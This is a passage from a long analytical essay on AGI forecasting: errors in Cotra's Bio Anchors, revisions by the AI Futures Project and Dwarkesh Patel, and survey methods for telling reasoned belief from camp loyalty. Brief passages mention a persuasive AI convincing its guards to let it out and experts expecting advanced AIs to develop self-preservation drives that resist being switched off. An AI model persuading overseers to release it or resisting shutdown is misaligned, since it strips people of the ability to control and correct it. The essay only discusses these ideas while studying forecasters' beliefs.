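| 8.5 months (the study adjusted equally far the other way) | 7.3-fold | 14 |
| 7.6 months (later data) | 8.3-fold | 13 |

Correcting the other errors too would lower the last figure only to about 12 years, so Alexander seems right that one parameter caused most of the error.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation, that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter did not accuse her of deception, only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time. The commenter thought the same pressure might explain why Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy put the risk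 of existential catastrophe from AI at only 5%.

The reader's main evidence was that Cotra and Carlsmith both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra lowered her median to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), and said most of the changes came from thinking and talking with people rather than from events. If events didn't cause the changes, the reader saw no clear reason for them to match the shift in opinion. But the reader also noted that both revisions came before the release of ChatGPT, which shifted opinion the most.

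Alexander replied that checking the details had made him less inclined to believe this. He said Cotra had little freedom to choose another number, because the AlexNet study was the only one of its kind at the time, and that nearly everything else in the model was about right. He thought the date would still have been much too late even if she had adjusted the study's figure the other way.

Alexander's last point seems wrong. An equally large adjustment in the other direction would have almost matched the later data, as the table shows. Cotra also mentioned a second study of algorithms, but it would not have helped much, since it suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. So she had some freedom, and she used it in the direction that made the forecast sound less startling. Her stated reason was good, however, and someone under no pressure could easily have made the same choice.

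The 2022 revision suggests that Cotra had freedom in her other assumptions too. The reader counted about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The most important was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, whereas she had previously pictured an AI that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially in science. If AI made AI research ten times faster, another ten years of work towards an AI scientist would take one year. She had also come to doubt that the first such systems would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting training to be so expensive.

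These are reasons, and the AI Futures Project still relies on the first. But they show that a careful person using almost the same model could have reached a date about ten years earlier. The revision also partly changed the event she was forecasting, so not all of the shift in her median came from expecting the same event sooner.

Another part of the model counts against the idea that Cotra was simply avoiding ridicule. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Bio Anchors predicted that companies would spend a billion dollars on a single training run in 2025. Two years after Bio Anchors, superforecasters expected the largest runs to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Someone who wanted to sound reasonable to the wider world would not have published Cotra's figure, so any pressure must have come from a smaller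 group.

Yudkowsky's own complaint is about that smaller group. He suspects that before ChatGPT, people who expected AGI within 30 years and put the chance of ruin above 10% had no power over how Open Philanthropy spent large sums, and that the funder never used its reputation to promote their views. He says that when it held a contest for essays that might change its views, the prizes predictably went to essays arguing for later dates and lower risk. One reply, from someone who knew the organisation, said that many staff already held the views he described as excluded, and that most of the funding for AI safety was aimed at scenarios with earlier dates or higher risk. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared drawing others into a race. If that is accurate, the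 published package was more cautious than what some people there believed, but because they wanted to avoid speeding up AI rather than to please anyone.

Alexander also says that the smaller errors all made the date later. This is only weak evidence of bias, because four independent errors, each equally likely to go either way, would all go the same way one time in eight. One badly measured parameter explains most of the error, and social pressure may have influenced the direction in which Cotra adjusted it. The reader concedes that the social pressure explanation is worryingly hard to falsify.

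Whatever caused the error, the belief that failed was an auxiliary one. Cotra's core idea, that computation drives AI progress smoothly enough to forecast, survived. Keeping that core passes part of Lakatos's test, because the corrected model makes a new prediction, AGI in about 2030, that could fail. This date agrees with current opinion, but that isn't independent support, because the people who hold that opinion know the same data. The error should also make forecasters spread their probabilities more widely. Bio Anchors gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by today's median forecast, partly because, as the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn noted, it treated its most important rates as fixed instead of uncertain.

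Early AGI leaves less time to prepare, so anyone who used Cotra's date as an input should have raised their p(doom) somewhat when the date moved earlier. Carlsmith's estimate of risk would have risen even if he had only been keeping his beliefs consistent, though the reader found it suspicious that the estimate followed the prevailing mood.

### The wrong lesson from GPT-5

Many people whom GPT-5 disappointed in 2025 became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, who complained that the disappointment had no bearing on their thesis. They asked in AI as Normal Technology how reliable people's evidence could be if one product release changed their view of AI's whole trajectory. They even considered GPT-5 a success of a kind, because it made existing abilities easier to use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users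 used one on any given day. Use of these reasoning models rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically.

Their complaint is mostly right, but there was a sound reason to move slightly toward their view. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to superintelligence arriving soon, 40% to the normal-technology account and 20% to AI progress stalling. She thinks the chance of a disappointing release is 30% on the first view, 50% on the second and 80% on the third. After the disappointment, her probabilities for the three views should be 25%, 42% and 33%, so normal technology gains two percentage points and the stall gains thirteen.

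If she had considered only the first two views and started at 50% each, the normal-technology account would have risen to 63%. This may be what happened in 2025. People who see the debate as a contest between two packages will credit one with whatever the other loses, even when the evidence favors a third view that neither camp holds.

The complaint raises a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor too. If neither a weak model nor a breakthrough counts for or against their thesis, some other evidence must. They did predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if the human forecasters worked in teams with simple automated tools.

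Some later evidence counts against the persuasion prediction. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This does not quite refute the prediction, because someone who gives money to charity and is glad of it afterwards hasn't acted against their own interests. The original essay included the words about self-interest, so this defence wasn't invented after the fact. But Narayanan and Kapoor chose persuasion as an example of a larger claim, that there are few real tasks on which AI can far surpass people. Tripling the results of professionals is evidence against that claim, even if it doesn't refute the prediction as worded. That wording may also be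 impossible to test directly, because an ethical experiment can hardly persuade people to ruin themselves.

The forecasting prediction has a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good forecasters already come close to the limit of what anyone could predict, and that this limit moves as data and training improve. Alexander had objected that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be perfect at forecasting. They replied that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that it grows as those tools, including AI, improve. That is a reasonable view of human ability, but it could make the prediction impossible to refute, because a human team allowed to use ever better AI might never fall far behind. Specifying now which "simple automated tools" the team may use would fix this.

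If AI does clearly win at both tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor should be less sure that superintelligence is impossible. They should also be less sure that people can keep AI under control, since a highly persuasive system could convince the people guarding it to let it out. But they should expect slow economic adoption about as much as before, because persuasive software doesn't rebuild a factory or shorten the approval of a medical device.

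Self-improvement matters more to their package, since they admit it would make them more likely to be wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published with Bommasani in November 2026, they take it more seriously than before but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence. They still argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change, and still recommend resilience.

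One belief therefore changed while related beliefs did not, which may be reasonable. Suppose their thesis has a 90% chance of being right without self-improvement and a 50% chance with it. Raising the chance of self-improvement from 10% to 30% should then lower their overall confidence from 86% to 78%, a meaningful drop but no reason to abandon the thesis. They don't publish probabilities, so readers can't check whether their confidence fell.

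They have at least said when their thesis will be challenged, which is once AI becomes capable enough to transform a particular field. They are developing a set of tests of AI agents, called HAL, to detect that point. Their account implies that the transformation will still take years after that. If several fields are transformed within months instead, that will count against the core of their view, because they could no longer blame a lack of capability.

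### The dates that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often, and more openly, than anyone else in the debate. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario in November 2025 to stress that 2027 had been only their most likely year. By then Kokotajlo was telling people to expect AGI around 2030. The main steps since then were:

| Date of update | Evidence | Result |
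|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Comparison of the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events | Measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| April 2026 | New information about AI progress over three months | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Effect of AI on programmers' speed, and companies' revenue | Dates slightly earlier; pace at 70–90% of the scenario's |
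| November 2026 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The steps don't form a single series because the milestones differ. A company has a superhuman AI researcher once it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The group's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is reassuring. On the usual theory of rational belief, a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go. If her dates slipped by a year every year, that would suggest she was revising them to protect a belief she already held. The AI Futures Project had also said in advance that it would revise in both directions.

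The method that produced the percentages deserves more suspicion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the scenario's. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if investment slowed. But almost any delay can be made to fit a scenario if its dates can be stretched, so a test also has to check whether it predicted the right events in roughly the right order.

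By that standard the record is mixed. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges the scenario's early-2026 chapter on automated coding accurate and its mid-2026 chapter more of a miss. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a national priority. The update reports no sign that this has happened. The scenario also has the leading American company secure against major criminal hackers by then, but the update does not judge the real leading companies to be that secure. The largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI.

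Slower progress explains some of this, but it won't for long. An event forecast for July 2026, fifteen months after publication, would be due in December 2026 at 75% of the predicted pace. If China still has no central project well into 2027, the explanation will have to be that the forecast was wrong about politics. Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts also suggest that politics is the likelier source of error. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted the technology with a precision that Narayanan and Kapoor call eerie, but he later conceded to one of them that its predictions about society had mostly pointed the wrong way. These errors are a reason to be less confident about what governments would do in a crisis, on which the policy half of his package depends, but not to distrust his model of AI research.

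The November revision was the most abrupt. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8), which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

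The revision followed from the group's model, in which AI's contribution to research is the most important quantity. It also relied heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of it in each case, its own contribution could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.4. Three months earlier, the group had found that AI's contribution to research was much further behind the scenario than most other things it measured. Either AI's effect on research grew very quickly between August and November, or one of the two measurements was badly off. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

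Kokotajlo's view of the danger has changed much less visibly than his dates. In 2024 he told the New York Times that his p(doom) was 70%. In July 2026, after his dates had moved later and then earlier again, he still thought people were more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies kept racing. Because the two statements have different conditions, his view could have changed moderately without their showing it.

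If someone's AGI timeline slips by a year or two, their p(doom) should change only moderately. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if the world adopts the plan in *AI 2040*, which would delay superintelligence by ten years. If the chance without the plan is between 50% and 70%, the plan lowers it by 35 to 55 percentage points, or 3.5 to 5.5 points per year of delay. At that rate, a two-year slip should lower his p(doom) by 7 to 11 points. The true figure is probably smaller, because the plan also includes inspections and a great deal of safety research, which two extra years of racing would not. His risk estimate could therefore stay nearly the same without his being stubborn, even if his dates moved by a year or two.

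The November revision should have a bigger effect on his view of the plan itself. In July the group put the chance of an agreement like the one in *AI 2040* at 5–20%, and such an agreement has to be in force before superintelligence arrives. If AI outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, the United States and China will have much less time to negotiate and build a system of inspections. Greater fear might make them move faster, but unless it speeds up diplomacy a great deal, anyone who accepts the new dates should think the plan less likely to succeed.

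### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, revised his timelines in the same week. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, or further. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

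A change this large can come from revising a single belief. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI would soon take over AI research, then saw progress in mathematics that was four times as likely if this was true as if it was false. They should raise the chance to 50%. Suppose they also thought early AGI and fast takeoff were each 80% likely if AI takes over the research and 20% likely if it doesn't. They should then raise both from 32% to 50%. One piece of evidence would have moved all three beliefs, but to an observer it would look as if the person had changed sides.

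Progress in mathematics supports Patel's new dates only to the extent that other work resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof within minutes, so an AI can try thousands of ideas and learn which ones work. AI research is partly similar. A new training method either improves a model's score or doesn't, but large experiments take weeks and use expensive chips, and somebody has to decide which to run. In many other fields, nobody can score an answer quickly. Kapoor and colleagues stress this difference between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. So progress in mathematics is fairly good evidence about AI research and much weaker evidence about work such as diplomacy or running a company.

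Someone could still argue that AI's success in mathematics will extend to AI research, and that automated researchers will then fix the remaining weaknesses in every other field. But each step adds doubt. A person who is 70% sure that AI will match the best AI researchers within two years, and 60% sure that, if it does, it will master every other field by 2030, should be only 42% sure that AI will master those fields by this route.

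In a 2025 essay, Patel said he expected AGI later than many of his guests did because of one of those weaknesses, that language models don't learn on the job. A human employee improves over months of feedback, while a model begins each conversation with the same abilities. Even a brilliant proof that takes an AI several days doesn't directly answer this objection. He could have decided that learning on the job matters less than he thought, or that automated researchers will soon solve the problem. Either would justify an earlier date, but only in the first case could AI replace many office workers without a new discovery.

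The story the reader told about Cotra could also be told about Patel, but it is less persuasive in his case. He moved in the direction that opinion was moving, three days after the AI Futures Project did, and he spends his working life talking to people who expect AGI soon. He also had something to lose, since he had argued publicly for later dates. But Cotra said that events had caused little of her change, whereas Patel named a public event that other people can examine. When new evidence is available to everyone, careful forecasters will tend to move together even if they never speak to one another.

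## What would tell the two explanations apart, and what do the data show?

One person's change of mind rarely shows which explanation is right, because a new argument and a wish to agree with colleagues can change the same beliefs at the same time. The two explanations make more distinct predictions about large groups, and researchers could test at least five of those differences.

| Test | If people reason from a shared model | If people fit their beliefs to a package |
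|---|---|---|
| Compare people who agree on the core belief | Their other answers don't correlate | Their other answers still correlate |
| Ask orthogonal questions | Answers don't correlate | Answers correlate |
| Change one belief with new evidence | Linked beliefs follow in proportion and the rest stay put | Nothing moves, or unrelated beliefs move too |
| Count departures from the package | Many people differ on a few answers | Most people give the package exactly |
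| Compare communities that have the same evidence | The same beliefs go together in each | Different beliefs go together in each |

### Holding the core belief fixed

If people derive their answers from one core belief, those answers should be uncorrelated among people who agree about that belief. In the earlier example, the correlation was 0.36 in the whole group but zero both among those who accepted the core belief M and among those who rejected it.

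Measurement error can leave some correlation even when M explains everything. If 10% of those who accept M and 10% of those who reject it misread the question and tick the wrong box, the other beliefs will correlate at 0.17 among those who ticked "accept". If M instead explains nothing and is just one more position of a camp, accepted by 80% of members and 20% of outsiders, the leftover correlation is 0.26. A researcher who found 0.2 could hardly tell whether M was a badly measured core belief or a belief that explains nothing. Asking about M several times in different words would help, because it would show how often people give the wrong answer by accident.

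Deference also produces correlated beliefs. People who took both M and their view of open-source AI from the same writer will agree about both, while someone who reached M independently could hold any view of open-source AI.

### Asking unrelated questions

We would expect answers to independent questions to correlate if they reflect a general mood, but not if they come from a shared model. Heninger lists ominous questions about climate and AI, and also suggests checking whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others. He thinks public health would be a good field to check.

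Careless answers hide a correlation of this kind. If half the variation in the answers to each question is random noise, a true correlation of 0.36 shrinks to 0.18. In a survey of about a hundred people, chance often produces correlations nearly that large. Some respondents inflate correlations instead, because they agree with almost any statement and so give matching answers on unrelated subjects.

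People who trust one writer on everything will also give matching answers to unrelated questions, so a correlation between those answers would count against a shared model without proving motivated coherence. Researchers could learn more by adding questions that no prominent writer has discussed. If people answer according to mood, their answers to these questions should correlate too. Trust in a writer or loyalty to a camp couldn't produce that correlation, because there would be no established view to copy.

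### Changing one belief

When evidence changes one belief, someone who reasons from a model should change only the beliefs that depend on it. Someone defending a package might change nothing, while someone switching packages might change every belief, including those the evidence has no bearing on.

People's answers also change when nothing has happened. A forecaster who says 60% in March and 70% in June may have learned something, or may just be in a different mood. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real updates from noise. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

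Deference is harder to rule out here. If a trusted forecaster revises five beliefs for good reasons, her followers may copy all five without knowing the reasons. Their answers will then change in the proportions that a shared model predicts.

### Cones and cylinders

Hedden suggests looking at how people's answers are distributed around a package. The distribution can be drawn as a map on which each point is a possible set of answers, similar sets are close together, and the height at each point is the number of people who give those answers. In his model, independent thinkers form a cone, with the most common set at the peak and each set that differs from it by one answer somewhat less common. People who copy all of a leader's answers form a cylinder, with many people at one point and few near it.

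People who reason imperfectly from a shared model should also form a cone, because they make different mistakes and weigh other evidence differently. Strong pressure to conform should produce a cylinder. But Hedden concedes that followers who copy only some of their leader's answers also form a cone, and the two cones can be identical. The table shows four groups gathered around a package of ten yes-or-no answers.

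| Group | Match all ten | Differ on one | Differ on two | Differ on three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers who copy every answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same followers, ticking the wrong box 5% of the time | 60% | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| People who reason their way to each answer with probability 0.8 | 11% | 27% | 30% | 32% |
| Followers who copy each answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise toss a coin | 11% | 27% | 30% | 32% |

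A little carelessness therefore makes a cylinder look like a steep cone. A group with a very strong model, whose members reach each answer with probability 0.95, would look exactly like the careless followers in the second row.

It may be more useful to look at which questions people in the same camp disagree on. If they share a model, they should differ most on questions the model hardly bears on. If they are loyal to the camp, they should differ most on questions the camp doesn't care about, even if the model gives a clear answer.

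### Comparing communities

Two beliefs that go together because of the evidence should do so in every community that has the evidence. If they go together because of a community's history, they might be paired differently in another community, as happened across the ten "worlds" in Macy's experiment.

Politics offers a precedent outside the laboratory. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) used surveys from 99 nations to test whether people with right-wing views on culture also hold right-wing views on economics. This pattern was uncommon. More often, the two correlated negatively, with cultural conservatives leaning towards left-wing economic policies. In two large American samples, by contrast, social and economic attitudes correlated positively, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.69.

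In the United States, people with traditional values often favor free markets, but in much of the world they don't. This is good evidence that neither view implies the other. It is weaker evidence that the packages are arbitrary, because people in different countries face different circumstances. Where the state protects traditional ways of life, for example, a cultural conservative may have good reason to want a larger state.

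Researchers could compare packages of AGI beliefs across countries or professions, but the results would be hard to interpret. Packages in Beijing and Boston may match only because people in both cities have read the same few essays. A slight change of meaning in translation could also make matching packages look different.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field's survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is one of the few to look for packages of beliefs among AI experts. Field invited about 1,090 people, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers formed two clusters.

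People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. Those who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

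These beliefs support one another, since a tool with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off. We would therefore expect a shared model to produce these clusters, but they would also appear if people had adopted the beliefs as a package.

The survey also provides little evidence about timelines, because its question was about when people should build AGI, not when they will. Answers ranged from never to as fast as possible and correlated strongly with views on risk. This is unsurprising, since anyone who fears a catastrophe will want to delay AGI, whether they expect it in 2030 or 2080. Another statement, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry.

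Many respondents held neither package in full. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 5% can think that people who say 50% are exaggerating and still want researchers to work on it.

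The question with the least logical connection to the others was whether some AIs may have welfare that people should care about. Answers to it hardly correlated with the rest, which favors a shared model over motivated coherence. Field adds that support for the idea was similar across professions, but it averaged 4.29 out of 5 among safety researchers, 3.29 among academics and 3.21 among people in industry.

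The sample contained only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. They differed sharply from everyone else on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, but because the group was so small, their differences on the two questions would together add only about 0.1 to the correlation. The weak overall correlation therefore doesn't show whether safety researchers have a distinctive package of beliefs.

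Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rate the statements again. Opinions barely changed. Field thinks people may have been defensive, but a reading of under five minutes was unlikely to change the mind of anyone who had already thought about the subject. None of the passages supplied evidence about one belief alone, so the experiment can't show whether changing one belief changes the beliefs linked to it.

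### Three pairs of answers

Heninger's quick look at AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers is closer to the question of timelines. He compared three pairs of answers:

- the year by which human-level AI is 50% likely, and the chance that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after it arrives
- the chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and the chance that vastly smarter AI would follow within two years
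- the chance of human-level AI within ten years, and the chance that people go extinct because they lose control of it

None of the pairs looked correlated. This is a problem for both explanations, because early AGI, fast takeoff and high p(doom) should go together whether people reason from a model like Kokotajlo's or copy a package like his. Heninger wasn't sure whether the researchers were using several detailed models or didn't have even a simple one. He gives no figures, so he may have missed a weak correlation, especially if many people answered carelessly.

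Perhaps only people who have followed the debate closely have packages of beliefs. In American politics, social and economic attitudes are more closely linked among politically sophisticated people. On five measures, the attitudes correlated at 0.50 to 0.77 in this group and at 0.31 to 0.60 among the less sophisticated. Well-informed people could have tighter packages because they reason more carefully about how beliefs fit together, or because they know better what their side believes.

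### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts the institute found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community.

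The sceptics and the worried experts read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they had hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates gave a reason that had little to do with the debate: politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

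Participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The best one for bringing the sides together was what an evaluation group now called METR would find about AI's ability to operate autonomously. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Both explanations predict a small figure. If the two sides reason from different models, their models may differ mainly on what happens after 2030, such as whether an AI much smarter than people would want to harm them. If the two sides are defending packages of beliefs, they won't expect any event to change their minds much.

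There is also a mathematical reason why the figure is small. The institute gives examples of fairly informative questions for a worried participant at 25% and a sceptic at 1%. Suppose both examples concern the same event, to which both people give a 20% chance:

| | Worried participant | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| If the event happens | 6.2% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
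| If it doesn't happen | 29.7% | 0.4% | 29.3 |

If the event happened, the gap would shrink to 2.8 points, but it probably won't happen, and that would widen the gap to 29.3 points. The expected gap is still 24 points (0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3). People shouldn't expect new evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average, so two people who give an event the same probability can't expect it to bring them closer, unless it might make them swap sides. A crux can reliably narrow a disagreement only if people also disagree about how likely the event is.

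The 5% figure doesn't show that anyone was stubborn, because two open-minded groups would get a similar result if they expected much the same events before 2030. To learn more, one would have to look separately at how likely each side thinks an event is and how far each side says the event would move its view.

The institute also asked about the next thousand years, this time counting large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. On this question, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried experts' was 40%, so the sceptics had evidently not just adopted the view that AI is safe. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about speed, though the longer-term question also covered more kinds of harm. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried experts started from the fact that many species died out after cleverer ones arrived.

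The other finding fits deference or loyalty better. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but it couldn't rule out that they would just be following their friends.

### What the newer panels add

The most useful recent data come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, where rapid progress means that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. They then forecast the economy under each scenario, so the survey can separate how likely they think rapid progress is from how much they think it would change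 the economy.

Kokotajlo's package of beliefs connects rapid AI progress with rapid economic change, but the evidence shows only a weak link, because knowing how soon AI can do a job doesn't help much in predicting how soon companies will let it.

Among the economists and AI experts in the survey, the chance respondents gave to rapid AI progress was barely related to the economic effects they expected from it. Those who gave it an above-median chance expected annual growth of 3.5% in 2030 if it happened, and so did the other respondents. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the first group expected 56% of adults to be working or looking for work, and the rest expected 55%.

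Beliefs with a clearer link did go together. Experts who expected growth of at least 5% in the rapid scenario thought only 48% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050, while the rest said 58%. This makes sense, because AI that can raise output so quickly could probably also replace many workers. A taste for dramatic predictions could also explain why the same people predicted high growth and heavy job losses, but it should have made them expect rapid progress too.

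A shared model predicts this pattern, in which beliefs correlate where the evidence links them and hardly at all where it doesn't. But only 31 experts were in the high-growth group, and they weren't asked about extinction or open-source AI. The researchers had also invited experts to review answers that looked inconsistent, which may have created some of the coherence, although the experts' changes hardly affected the overall results.

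The survey also casts doubt on the idea that one belief about the pace of AI explains most disagreements. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the experts' forecasts of economic growth in 2050. Disagreement about AI's effects at a given pace accounted for 26% of it, and disagreement about the pace accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each expert's own uncertainty. Pace mattered little partly because most experts expected even rapid progress to raise growth only modestly. If these experts have a core belief, it is more likely to be about how economies absorb technology than about how fast AI improves.

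The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) allows a rough comparison of communities. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between people, yet computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers on average. One panellist saw a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". If there are camps, they evidently cut across professions. But similar averages don't show that the same beliefs go together in each profession. Economists and computer scientists could have the same median timeline and median view of regulation even if short timelines went with support for regulation in one group and opposition to it in the other.

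In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also repeated a LEAP question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. Some of those who moved had presumably learned something, and others may just have been inconsistent. The answers to this one question can't distinguish the two groups or show whether people who came to expect more from AI also changed their views on its dangers.

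LEAP's question about the pace of progress has a different problem. It asked people what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal points out that this mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about how the panel will vote. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks a fifth of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 20% for rapid. So should someone who sees a 20% chance that progress will be so clearly rapid that the whole panel calls it that, and is certain that no one will otherwise. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stand. But the error matters more for anyone looking for packages, because two people with very different views could seem to agree.

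### A study that could separate them

In a better study, researchers would first ask people how their beliefs are linked. For example, they would ask how likely people think a fast takeoff is if AGI arrives before 2035, and how likely if it doesn't. They could then compare each person's later revisions with that person's own model, without having to decide which model is right.

The questions would cover the core beliefs of both camps, conclusions that depend on those beliefs, and unrelated subjects such as public health. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a yearly survey that could supply some of the short-term questions. That survey reflects a worldview similar to that of *AI 2027*, so the study would need an equal number of questions about how quickly hospitals, courts and factories adopt AI.

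Participants would answer alone at first and name the people they relied on for each answer. The study shouldn't begin with the Delphi method, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes as a way of building consensus through rounds of anonymous feedback. Delphi may improve a group's forecasts, but it would create some of the agreement the study is meant to explain.

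If two orthogonal beliefs have a true correlation of 0.2 and noise halves the measured correlation to 0.1, the study would need about 790 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. There may not be that many serious AI forecasters. Asking each question twice in different words and averaging the answers would raise the measured correlation to about 0.13 and cut the number of participants needed to about 440. Some participants should come from communities that read little of one another's work.

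Next, researchers would give randomly chosen participants new, accurate evidence about a single belief. One group might see unpublished measurements of how much AI speeds up research, another data on how quickly hospitals adopt new software, and a third nothing. If participants reason from models, the first group should revise its timelines and any other beliefs its members had linked to research speed, by roughly the amounts their earlier answers imply. Its views on hospitals should barely change. If participants are protecting a package of beliefs, they should accept evidence that suits their camp more readily than equally reliable evidence that doesn't, or revise beliefs they had said were unrelated.

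Telling trust from loyalty would require a separate experiment. Participants would answer an obscure question with a checkable answer, then learn what two advisers think. The advisers would have equally good records on similar questions, but only one would belong to the participant's camp. Participants who want to be accurate should give both advisers the same weight, especially if the researchers pay for correct answers. If participants still move further towards the adviser from their own camp, that would be hard to explain as reasonable deference.

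Researchers would also have to avoid making people more consistent than they normally are. Someone who answers questions about timelines, takeoff and extinction on one page will notice how the answers fit together and may adjust them. Spreading the questions over several months would reduce this, though events would then change some people's beliefs between questions.
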